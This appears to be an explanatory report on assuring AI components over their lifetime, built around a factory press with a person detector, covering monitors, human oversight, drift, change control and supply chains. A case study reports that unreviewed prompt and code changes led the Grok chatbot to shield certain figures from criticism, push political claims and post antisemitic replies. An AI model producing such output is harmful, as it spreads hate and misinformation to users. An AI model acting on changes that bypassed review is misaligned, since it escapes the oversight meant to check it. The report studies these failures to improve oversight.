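| Environment | The component's surroundings and inputs | A light meter, and a sensor on the camera bracket | The arm slows in poor light and stops if the bracket moves |
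| Health | The component's internal state | The detector's confidence in its own answer | Several low values in a row stop the arm |
| Behaviour | The component's outputs | A rule that people cannot vanish from the zone | The arm stays stopped for two seconds after the last image with a person |

A light meter is easy to install, but light is only one part of the operating domain, and the meter still gives a normal reading when the camera lens is greasy or low sun shines straight into it. Deciding whether a whole image meets the intended conditions is much harder than comparing a number with a limit, and Adelard thinks it may be infeasible with current technology. A learned monitor can compare each image with the training data, but it shares that data's gaps and mislabelled scenes, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on one. It may be simpler to change the surroundings, for example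 by installing more lamps and checking that they are on.

For a health monitor, developers can train the model to produce a confidence value, calculate one from the strength of its output signal, or test whether its answer changes when the input changes slightly. Adelard warns against treating any such value as a probability. A confidence of 0.99 does not mean the detector gets one such image in a hundred wrong, so the factory cannot use it to calculate how often the press will fail to stop. The value also comes from the component it is supposed to check. A detector that has learned to treat kneeling people as empty floor may well report an empty zone with high confidence.

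A behaviour monitor applies limits that engineers can write down. At ten images per second, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second moves 16 centimetres between images, so someone in the middle of the zone cannot leave it before the next image. If the detector reports a person there and then an empty floor, the monitor keeps the arm stopped. This helps when the detector flickers between outputs, but it does not protect someone the detector never reports, because "empty" is a normal output.

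A cleaner kneeling in good light could therefore get past all three monitors. The light barrier would still detect anyone who came within the last metre, because it doesn't use the camera.

Every monitor also needs a safe response when it finds a problem. Adelard expects the system either to enter a safe state or to hand over control. Conventional software can rarely take over a task that needed AI, so the handover will probably be to a person. The press can simply stop, but a car in fast traffic has no equally simple option, and its driver may have only seconds to work out what has gone wrong.

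### Where to set the limits

Adelard distinguishes three regions to decide when monitors should step in. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system stays safe, and engineers derive it from the safety requirements and the hazard analysis. The effective region contains the conditions in which the component works, as shown by specifications and tests. The operating envelope covers normal use and should lie inside both.

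Suppose tests show that the detector works at 200 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface) or more. At 150 lux with the arm moving very slowly, the detector may fail, but the press is safe because the arm can stop almost at once. The press is unsafe at 500 lux with an overloaded arm, even though the detector works, because the arm is too heavy to stop in time. The factory could set its envelope at 300 lux or more with normal loads, where the detector works and the press is safe.

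If a lamp fails and the light drops to 250 lux, the press has left its envelope but is still in the safe and effective regions. The controller can log the change and call an electrician while production continues. At 150 lux, the controller has to slow the arm.

A more cautious factory would slow the arm whenever the light left the envelope, but this would reduce production. Suppose the press runs for 120 hours a week, and the light is below 200 lux for 6 of those hours, below 300 for 15 and below 400 for 40. Slowing the arm below 200 lux would affect 5% of the week's running time, while a limit of 300 lux would affect 12.5% and a limit of 400 would affect a third. The strictest policy would be to use the detector only on tested inputs, but Adelard notes that this would sacrifice much of AI's ability to handle new ones.

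Even a strict limit does not guarantee that the detector will perform well within it. At 500 lux, for example, the detector might still miss a person in one posture and one kind of coat.

Some uses of AI largely avoid this trade-off because people can check the output before using it. If an AI model designs a hundred brackets for the press and 99 are useless, an engineer can calculate the strength of each and keep the good one. There is no time to check the press controller's output this way when somebody is walking towards the arm.

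### From a suspicion to a correction

People can notice problems that no monitor covers. Adelard breaks their work into eight activities, which the factory might go through as follows.

An operator sees a colleague crouch at the edge of the zone while the arm keeps moving, and suspects that something may be wrong. This suspicion is problem detection. It needs no proof, and Adelard wants operators to raise a concern even if it turns out to be unfounded. The operator tells the shift leader, which is problem indication. The shift leader locks the arm and asks the colleague to crouch in the same place. The detector reports an empty zone again, so the shift leader knows there is an error (error detection) and reports it to the engineer (error indication).

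The engineer investigates the error by reading the log and finds that somebody raised the threshold on Tuesday for a rush order, which explains the error. The engineer restores the old threshold to prevent further harm (error control) and makes future temporary changes expire automatically so that the same error does not happen again (error correction).

Adelard lists error control near the end, but in the factory it has to come right after the first suspicion. Locking the arm for ten minutes causes little disruption, whereas the investigation might take all day.

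The later steps depend on what the system has recorded. Adelard wants users to be able to examine logs and recent outputs, and to return the system to a trusted state. Without the log, the engineer might have blamed the training data and spent weeks collecting pictures of crouching people. An explanation from the detector would also help, but Adelard says current AI cannot meaningfully explain why it produced a particular output.

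The sequence also depends on somebody noticing a symptom, and some errors have none. If the colleague had been crouching behind a pallet, the operator would have seen an empty floor, just as the detector reported.

### A budget of four seconds

Investigating an error can take hours, but an operator has only seconds to prevent an injury. Suppose the operator has a stop button within reach, and someone 6.4 metres from the arm walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, which means they will reach it in 4 seconds. The brake is worn, so the arm takes one second to halt.

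| Step | Time needed | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the person | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Decide to stop the arm | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Press the button | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Arm comes to a halt | 1.0 s | 4.5 s |

The arm stops half a second too late. A new brake would halve the stopping time and cut the total to exactly 4 seconds, with no margin. If these are average times, the operator would still be late in about half of cases.

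The factory could save the second the operator spends deciding by telling them to press stop whenever anyone approaches. With the worn brake, the arm would then halt after 3.5 seconds, half a second before the person arrived. But an operator who follows this rule performs the same task as the detector, so there is little point in having the detector.

An operator who only supervises the detector has even less time, because they can't notice a failure until the detector should have reacted. The detector's zone begins 3 metres from the arm, a distance a person walking covers in 1.9 seconds. Even if the operator recognised the failure instantly, deciding, pressing the button and halting the arm would take 2.5 seconds.

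Manheim and Homewood describe a basic way for supervision to fail, in which harm arrives before a person can understand the situation and react. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that people may have less time to respond to faults as AI systems become more autonomous. Paying closer attention cannot solve the problem if even an alert operator has too little time to respond.

A light barrier reacts much faster, but it relies on the same brake. At one metre from the arm, it gives about 0.6 seconds of warning, which is just enough if the brake takes half a second but too little now that wear has slowed it to a full second. The worn brake is therefore a common cause that weakens every protection that works by stopping the arm. Until somebody repairs the brake, the barrier needs to be more than 1.6 metres from the arm.

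The operator is better suited to slower dangers, such as a failed lamp, a contractor setting up a ladder, or a fitter who has been working behind a pallet for several minutes.

### Do people notice when AI is wrong?

The time budget also assumes that the operator is watching. With 200 entries a week, a detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 will miss someone about every five weeks. A detector that misses 1 in 10,000 will miss someone about once a year. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. A better detector makes the problem worse by encouraging complacency.

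Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when it is wrong. It can cause errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no prompt. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the general public responded to advice from an AI decision aid. The public followed incorrect advice in 143 cases (9.0%) and the cadets in 20 (3.9%), a statistically significant difference. The low rates are encouraging, and the cadets' training or selection may explain their better result. But the experiment could measure only errors of commission. The main danger at the press is omission, because a detector that misses someone gives no prompt to act.

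The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which gives more detail on the experiment, found that the tendency to underreport errors to save work was weak. People who disliked AI wrongly changed more correct labels, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

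Seeing three errors at the start had little or no lasting effect on how people judged the later labels. This suggests that a factory cannot rely on showing new operators a few of the detector's mistakes to make them watchful. When corrections become training data, the next detector will also partly reflect how much the people who made them liked AI.

Some evidence suggests that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their real work, the studies found much weaker evidence of bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants in the other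 experiments had no reason to check the AI properly. Press operators know their work and have a stake in it, so they may do better than the online workers, unless their pay depends on output.

Helping people check an AI system is also hard. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested asking people to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and giving them structured guidance for researching its claims. It reports difficulty helping someone who knows that the AI is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time."

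### What happens to skill

A supervisor must also stay able to do the work that the AI has taken over. Adelard wants operators in nuclear plants to be able to perform the task themselves, manually or with conventional tools. The best-known evidence that AI might erode such skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

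In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the screen. Doctors then did some examinations with the AI and some without. The study covered only examinations done without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

Zhou (2025) reviews the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex. *The Hospitalist* reports that the rate fell at every centre, but by very different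 amounts.

The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain the result. Zhou points out that it did not report withdrawal time, the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they drew the camera out, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The paper also doesn't fully explain why patients seen after AI was introduced had colonoscopies without it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer growths with or without AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead.

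A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
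|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. The trial is limited because some of these doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and because its measure is less well established than the one used in the Polish study.

The two results are compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same months, while the Norwegian trial measured performance after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, which also fits Osmani's idea of a change in habits. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and in a published reply to critics he and two Polish colleagues described the earlier one as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of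 AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who learned with AI did better later, though the study covered only six doctors.

A temporary loss could still hurt somebody. If operators have stopped glancing at the floor because the press normally stops by itself, the first shift after the detector breaks down will be the most dangerous. The factory could run the arm slowly on that shift. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate checks of how well people perform with and without it. They also argue that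 practising a task less is not harmful in itself if people use the attention they save for something more valuable. This is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the old skill as a backup.

### Does the human in the loop exist to take the blame?

Adelard observes that companies often include a human as a "liability sink", someone who is held responsible for an AI system's errors but may have no reliable way to spot them. Gaube and colleagues warn that responsibility can shift from designers and organisations to individual supervisors, who become scapegoats. Manheim and Homewood write that in some systems people are present only to tick a box, and the design does not allow for their judgment.

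Fear of blame can also make supervision worse. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, told the Science Media Centre that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing may feel safer. A press operator faces similar pressure, because needless stops show up in the production figures.

Gaube and colleagues offer a way to judge whether a supervisor has a real chance of preventing harm. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene, which they consider effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Monitoring can succeed only if the right information is available and the supervisor can detect it and interprets it correctly. Intervention can succeed only if the supervisor is able to act and there is an action that would work in the circumstances.

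They also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, where people look for patterns and change the system, and from compliance oversight, where people enforce rules and contracts. The table applies the five conditions to two jobs in the factory, for a case where the detector has missed somebody.

| Condition | Operator watching the arm | Engineer reading the weekly log |
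|---|---|---|
| Information is available | Only if the person is in view | Yes, if the light barrier records probable misses |
| Supervisor can detect it | Doubtful after weeks without a miss | Yes, if the log lists probable misses separately |
| Supervisor interprets it correctly | Has about a second to do so | Has hours, and can look at saved images |
| Supervisor is able to act | Has a stop button, but may fear complaints | Needs authority to lower the threshold |
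| Action would work | No, the arm halts too late | Yes, for future entries |

The charge is largely justified in the operator's case. An accident report that said only that the operator "failed to press stop" would blame someone who had almost no chance of preventing the injury. The engineer, however, has time, information and an effective remedy, and could fairly be asked to explain a month of unread logs.

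The framework still needs testing. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two people shared the same supervisory duty and that each might leave it to the other. This useful finding shows that the template helps people think about supervision, but it doesn't show that the template reduces harm.

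Some human supervisors deserve part of the blame, including the distracted operator in Tempe, who had time to react. Manheim and Homewood still put the burden on the organisation to prove that its supervision is adequate for the risk, not just that a human is in the loop.

The factory could get that evidence from an experiment. It could switch off the detector's output during ordinary shifts without telling the operators when, keep everyone else away and roll a dummy towards the arm. If nearly all the operators stop the arm in time, the factory can count them as a protection in its safety case. If they don't, it should state there that operators cannot protect a person the detector misses. The operators should keep the stop button either way, since they may still catch slower dangers.

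## Maintenance: updates, drift and control of changes

Anyone who runs a press for years will change something around it. Staff replace burnt-out lamps and failed cameras, the factory buys bigger carts, and the engineer retrains the detector to fix mistakes that operators report. Any of these changes can invalidate the evidence in the safety case, even if it looks too minor to check.

### Why a local repair needs a global check

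Retraining a detector to correct one mistake can change its answers on every image, because all its outputs depend on the same weights. A toy detector with two weights illustrates the problem.

The detector rates each image from 0 to 1 on how strongly something looks upright (u) and how strongly something dark stands out near the floor (f). The score is 0.6u + 0.2f, and the controller stops the press when the score is 0.50 or more. This detector catches a standing person but misses a kneeling cleaner. The engineer retrains it with pictures of kneeling people, and the formula becomes 0.6u + 0.52f. The press now stops for the cleaner, but also for a loaded cart. When the production manager complains, the engineer raises the threshold to 0.55.

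| Image | u | f | Original score | Retrained score | Stop at 0.50? | Stop at 0.55? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling cleaner | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Loaded cart | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Standing person | 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Yes | No |

Both repairs did what the engineer wanted, and tests with the cleaner and the cart would both pass. But the press no longer stops for someone standing upright, as it did before the repairs. A careful engineer could predict this with two weights, but a real detector may have millions, and nobody can list the images whose scores a repair will push across the threshold.

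For this reason, Adelard expects any change to the data, the algorithm or the training process to require complete revalidation of the trained model, as well as a check of whatever changed. The same applies to other parts of the system that could affect the output. For instance, a new version of the program that shrinks the camera images might blur the edge of a hand slightly differently, so that the same weights produce a different score. The IET therefore wants configuration control to cover hardware, operating systems, communications, third-party code and AI tools as well as data.

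Chatbots can also change through their system prompts, where one added sentence can affect answers on any subject.

### Drift

A detector can also get worse when nobody changes it. Drift is a change in the conditions around a component that makes its training and test data less representative of the work it now does. The table groups some common maintenance jobs by what they change. In the table, the component consists of the weights, the settings and the image-processing software.

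| Maintenance work | What changes | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on recent images | Component | Images from the summer contain no winter coats |
| Raising the threshold | Component | The press ignores people with low scores |
| Updating the image-processing software | Component | The same weights receive different numbers |
| Replacing the camera | Environment | People look smaller or have different colours |
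| Fitting brighter lamps | Environment | Shadows become harder |
| Buying new overalls | Environment | People blend into the floor |

Restoring the old version should fix the misses if an update caused them, but it will probably miss the same people if the cause is new overalls. The engineer can check whether the detector has changed by running it on the stored test images from its release. If the scores match the original ones, the component has not changed, and the cause is in the camera or the scene.

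Slow drift is easy to overlook. Suppose dirt on the lens lowers every score by 0.01 a week. In the toy detector, the standing person's score falls from 0.54 to 0.49 in five weeks, below the threshold of 0.50, although no weekly comparison shows a difference of more than 0.01. The factory should therefore compare each week's figures with those from the release. An operator could put a dummy on a marked spot every Monday and record its score.

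Once the factory has found drift, a quick adjustment, such as a lower threshold for dim images, may not reliably correct it. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, a study of skin-cancer images, found that a model's calibration (how well its stated probabilities match real frequencies) drifted when the patient group changed, and that correcting a single parameter to suit the new group was unreliable.

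A detector that kept learning during operation might adapt to drift on its own. Adelard thinks such a component would be infeasible to justify in most cases, because the safety case would have to show that every change it could make to itself was safe.

### Replacing the camera, step by step

Suppose the camera above the press fails and its maker no longer sells that model. The replacement has a wider lens. The factory puts up a temporary fence so that nobody depends on the detector during the work.

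The fitter starts with a change request, which states what will change and why. This step fails if nobody realises a request is necessary. A fitter may think of a camera as a spare part, and a supplier may alter the camera's built-in software without telling the factory. Adelard makes the operator of the system responsible for deciding how to identify changes that could affect the AI. A simple method is to list the items that nobody may alter without a request, including the lamps and the camera bracket.

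The engineer then carries out an impact analysis to work out what the change could affect. The old lens covered 6 metres of floor and the new one covers 8, so at the same image size a person who was 40 pixels wide is now only 30. The edges of the marked zone have also moved in the image. The new camera takes 0.15 seconds longer to deliver each picture, which uses up one or two of the 13 images in which the detector has to recognise somebody. All the training and test images came through the old lens. Adelard says the component needs an update unless the factory can show that those images still suit the new lens, so the engineer proposes to retrain the component.

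Someone other than the engineer has to approve this plan. The safety manager looks for gaps in the impact analysis and sets the pass criteria before there are any results. It helps to enforce the rule technically, because people can ignore a written rule. For example, the controller can be set up to load only detectors that two people have digitally signed.

After approval, the engineer builds version 15 of the detector and records everything needed to build it again: the images and labels, the training code, the software libraries, the settings and the threshold. The record also includes the camera model and its built-in software, because the factory will test the detector with that camera and software and has no evidence about other combinations.

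Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. The factory borrows an old camera from another press, mounts it beside the new one, and records staged entries with both at once, so that it can compare version 14 on the old camera with version 15 on the new one. The tests have to include people standing in good light, even though nobody was worried about those cases.

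A new version can miss fewer people overall and still fail in cases the old version handled. On 1,000 deliberately difficult entries, version 14 might miss 30 people and version 15 only 24. The new version could have fixed 20 misses and introduced 14 others. The engineer should look at all 14, because they may have something in common, such as the person being at the edge of the wider lens's view. The count of failure-free tests restarts from zero with the new version.

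If the company has several similar presses, it can put version 15 on one of them first. A limited rollout keeps the damage small, but it may be too short to reveal much. Suppose the new version has a fault that affects 1 entry in 500, and 200 people enter the zone each week. The fault has only about a 33% chance of occurring in the first week, and about an 80% chance of occurring within four weeks. It may also occur without anybody noticing.

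During the rollout, the engineer tracks needless stops and the probable misses that the light barrier records, and compares both with the figures from before the change. The approved plan should specify in advance which figures will end the trial. Otherwise the people who did the work will be tempted to explain away each bad week.

The last step is to make sure the factory can return to the old version. Loading version 14 takes a minute, but nobody has tested it with the new lens. A full return would also require the old camera, which is broken, so the factory has to keep the fence until it has shown that version 15 works.

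### Grok's instructions

The chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. It went wrong several times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. In February, it temporarily refused to use sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (Fortune, 2025). Because users could read Grok's prompt, they found the instruction, and xAI withdrew it.

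A more serious change followed on 14 May, when Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. The statement did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review.

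xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised further checks to prevent employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a monitoring team working around the clock to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes much of xAI's explanation. xAI said that at about 11 pm on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot had unexpectedly added instructions the company no longer meant to use. It said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

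xAI tested the instructions separately and identified the ones responsible. They described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, and told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply engagingly, like a human. When a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok to reinforce it. Asking a chatbot to match the tone of a post may be harmless in most threads, so a reviewer reading that line alone might well have approved it.

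xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3.13 that afternoon, some 16 hours after the update and at least three hours after noticing the problem. It deleted the instructions and then tested the whole system on simulations of the threads that had triggered the replies. It also said it had added new monitoring tools and pre-release processes.

The promises made in May concerned people who edited the prompt. In July, the instructions arrived through code, so a rule about editing the prompt could have worked perfectly without catching them. Publishing the prompts did not help either, because the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, as Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. The company updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically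 when it goes into use. A factory has the same problem if its maintenance log lists version 14 while the controller runs another version. The controller should report its version and checksum each time it starts.

Outsiders still have little evidence about how well the new checks work. US lawmakers asked xAI what it had put in place after May, and whether tests before the May and July updates had given any warning (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). xAI's later safety framework (2026) lists events that may lead the company to re-evaluate a model, including an updated model, a serious incident and a riskier use of the model in its systems. The list does not specifically mention changes to the prompt or the surrounding code, although the framework relies on system prompts as a safeguard.

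### How Claude got worse while its tests looked normal

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, explains how routine infrastructure work made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September, even though nobody bypassed a review. The three faults overlapped, which made each harder to find.

The first began on 5 August, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how the system shared work among servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected. Some had far more, because a conversation that reached the wrong server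 tended to stay there.

A second fault came from a wrong setting introduced on 25 August. Claude writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. The error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged, so an answer in English might contain a few Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

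The third case is an example of a repair that could not be checked locally. In December 2024, engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable token on Google's TPU chips, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit, so different parts of the system could rank different tokens as most probable. On 26 August they released a proper repair and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.

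The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the system used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and for certain configurations this method occasionally returned completely wrong results. The bug came and went with unrelated factors, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

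Before releasing such changes, the company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks, and tried new versions on small "canary" groups. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, and the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made the problems hard to reproduce. Reports also differed so much between platforms that they looked like random variation. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routine change.

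A small trial can miss a fault like the first one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a trial of 200 separate requests has a 20% chance of including no misrouted requests. Where the test runs matters even more. On Google Cloud's platform the same fault affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, so a trial there would almost certainly have found nothing. A test that sends its questions straight to a correctly configured server would never detect the fault.

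Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and that it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also promised better tools for investigating complaints while preserving privacy. These measures fit the causes it described, although it gave no figures for how much more sensitive the new tests are. Its account is more useful to other engineers than xAI's statements because it gives dates and percentages. xAI described the effects in detail but said little about the failed review.

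### Plans approved in advance

Medical AI needs corrections too, and manufacturers in the United States may have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making them. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for certain future changes when it first submits the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaces a version from December 2024.

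The manufacturer's plan must describe the intended modifications in advance, set out how they will be developed, validated and introduced, and assess their likely impact. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a paper from a surgeons' society, adds that the acceptance criteria must be in place beforehand. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new submission for each. The FDA's guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

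If the factory had a similar arrangement with an inspectorate, its plan might allow it to retrain the detector for a new camera of at least the same resolution, if the detector then passed a stated set of staged entries. The factory would still have to do all the testing, but it would not need another outside review. Using the detector on a packing robot would still require new approval.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has gone through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease it clears). The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They also compared the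 two versions within subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not meaningfully worse. Without this comparison, a new version that scored 82% could pass against a target of 80% even if the old version had scored 90%.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). In a different sample, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%).

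Dabek and colleagues call the low figure a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. One barrier may be that a manufacturer has to predict its changes and commit to a standard for them before it knows how well they will work. Only 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol for making them, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. These counts don't show whether devices with plans get safer or earlier updates.

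### When a repair cannot wait

A known fault can hurt people while its fix awaits approval. The surgeons' paper warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay improvements for patients.

Suppose the factory discovers a fault that makes the detector miss one person a week, and full approval of a repair takes six weeks. Waiting means six misses. An immediate, unreviewed repair removes the fault, but perhaps has a 1 in 10 chance of introducing another that makes the detector miss five people a week for six weeks before somebody finds it. The expected number of misses is then 0.1 × 5 × 6, or three, so the hasty repair looks better. If the chance of a new fault is 1 in 5, the two options are equal. But nobody can estimate that chance well for a retrained detector, and the engineer who wants to release the repair is likely to underestimate it.

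The factory can avoid choosing between them by stopping the press or fencing it off. It makes sense to let any shift leader do that at once, and to let the engineer restore a tested combination of detector and camera, with a review the next day. Reverting a change should require less evidence than making one. Anthropic followed this principle when it reversed the third change on Sonnet 4 even though it couldn't reproduce the bug there. Lowering the detection threshold in an emergency is riskier than it looks, because it will cause more needless stops, and operators may respond by muting the alarm.

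Stopping some systems causes harm. If a hospital switches off a diagnostic tool, doctors may take longer to find a disease, and going back to the old version may not help because it may contain the fault that needs repair. An emergency release may be the better choice. A second person should still approve it, even at night, and it should expire after a few days unless it passes the full tests. The organisation should also count its emergency releases. If half of all changes are "urgent", either the normal process is too slow or people are using the exception to avoid it.

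Many urgent repairs are foreseeable. Cameras fail, so the factory could buy a spare of the same model now, test it with the current detector and store it with its settings locked. A fitter could then replace a broken camera under a procedure that the safety manager has already approved, run a short check with a dummy, and have the press working again the same day.

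## Dividing responsibility among many organisations

A plant owner would rarely do all this work in-house. It would more likely buy the press from an integrator, a company that combines the machine, camera, detector and controller into one system. The integrator licenses the detector from a model developer, which pays another firm to label its images. A contractor maintains the press once it is running. An insurer and a regulator also influence the detector without working on it directly.

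| Organisation | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Labels, working rules, staffing | The images and instructions it receives |
| Model developer | Training data, loss, weights, updates | Its own tests, and images from the plant if the owner sends them |
| Integrator | Camera position, threshold, controller, light barrier | The whole system, but usually only until handover |
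| Plant owner | Lighting, loads, shifts, production targets | Daily stops and near misses, but not the training data |
| Maintenance contractor | Camera, lamps, brake | The parts it services and their manuals |
| Insurer | Premiums, exclusions, conditions of cover | Claims from many plants, mostly after an injury |
| Regulator | Legal requirements, orders to stop a machine | Documents, inspections, reported accidents |

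The insurer's influence is easy to overlook. If it gives plants a discount for an AI camera but none for a light barrier, a plant owner may decide at the next refit that the barrier is not worth repairing. The press would then lose the device that caught the camera's misses, even though the camera itself had not changed.

### A fault that nobody made

Some faults come from a combination of changes by different organisations, and nobody listed in the table is well placed to catch them. A person who walks into the zone reaches the arm in about 1.88 seconds. Suppose that at handover the camera and detector together need 0.90 seconds to recognise a person and the arm needs 0.50 seconds to stop, which leaves a margin of 0.48 seconds. Three organisations then each make a reasonable change.

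| Change | Made by | Extra time | Margin if nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update compares more images before deciding, to reduce needless stops | Model developer | 0.20 s | 0.28 s |
| A replacement camera delivers pictures more slowly | Maintenance contractor | 0.15 s | 0.33 s |
| A heavier gripper makes the arm slower to stop | Plant owner | 0.20 s | 0.28 s |

Any two of these changes would still leave enough time. With all three, the press needs 1.95 seconds and the arm stops 0.07 seconds too late. Each organisation could test its own change against the figures from handover, find that it passed, and honestly report that the press was safe. The integrator knew the whole time budget but has moved on to other customers. The plant owner sees the press every day but does not know how many images the new version compares.

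*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for effects that build up as components interact along a supply chain. Its example is a mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a third-party AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the employee's passing stress leads to a formal report.

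The paper argues that AI audits mostly examine either the underlying model or the finished application. Auditing the model leaves out the database and the crisis classifier, while auditing the application may reveal the unwanted report but not which combination of components produced it. Each organisation can generally see and control only the components it manages, so usually nobody can observe the whole chain.

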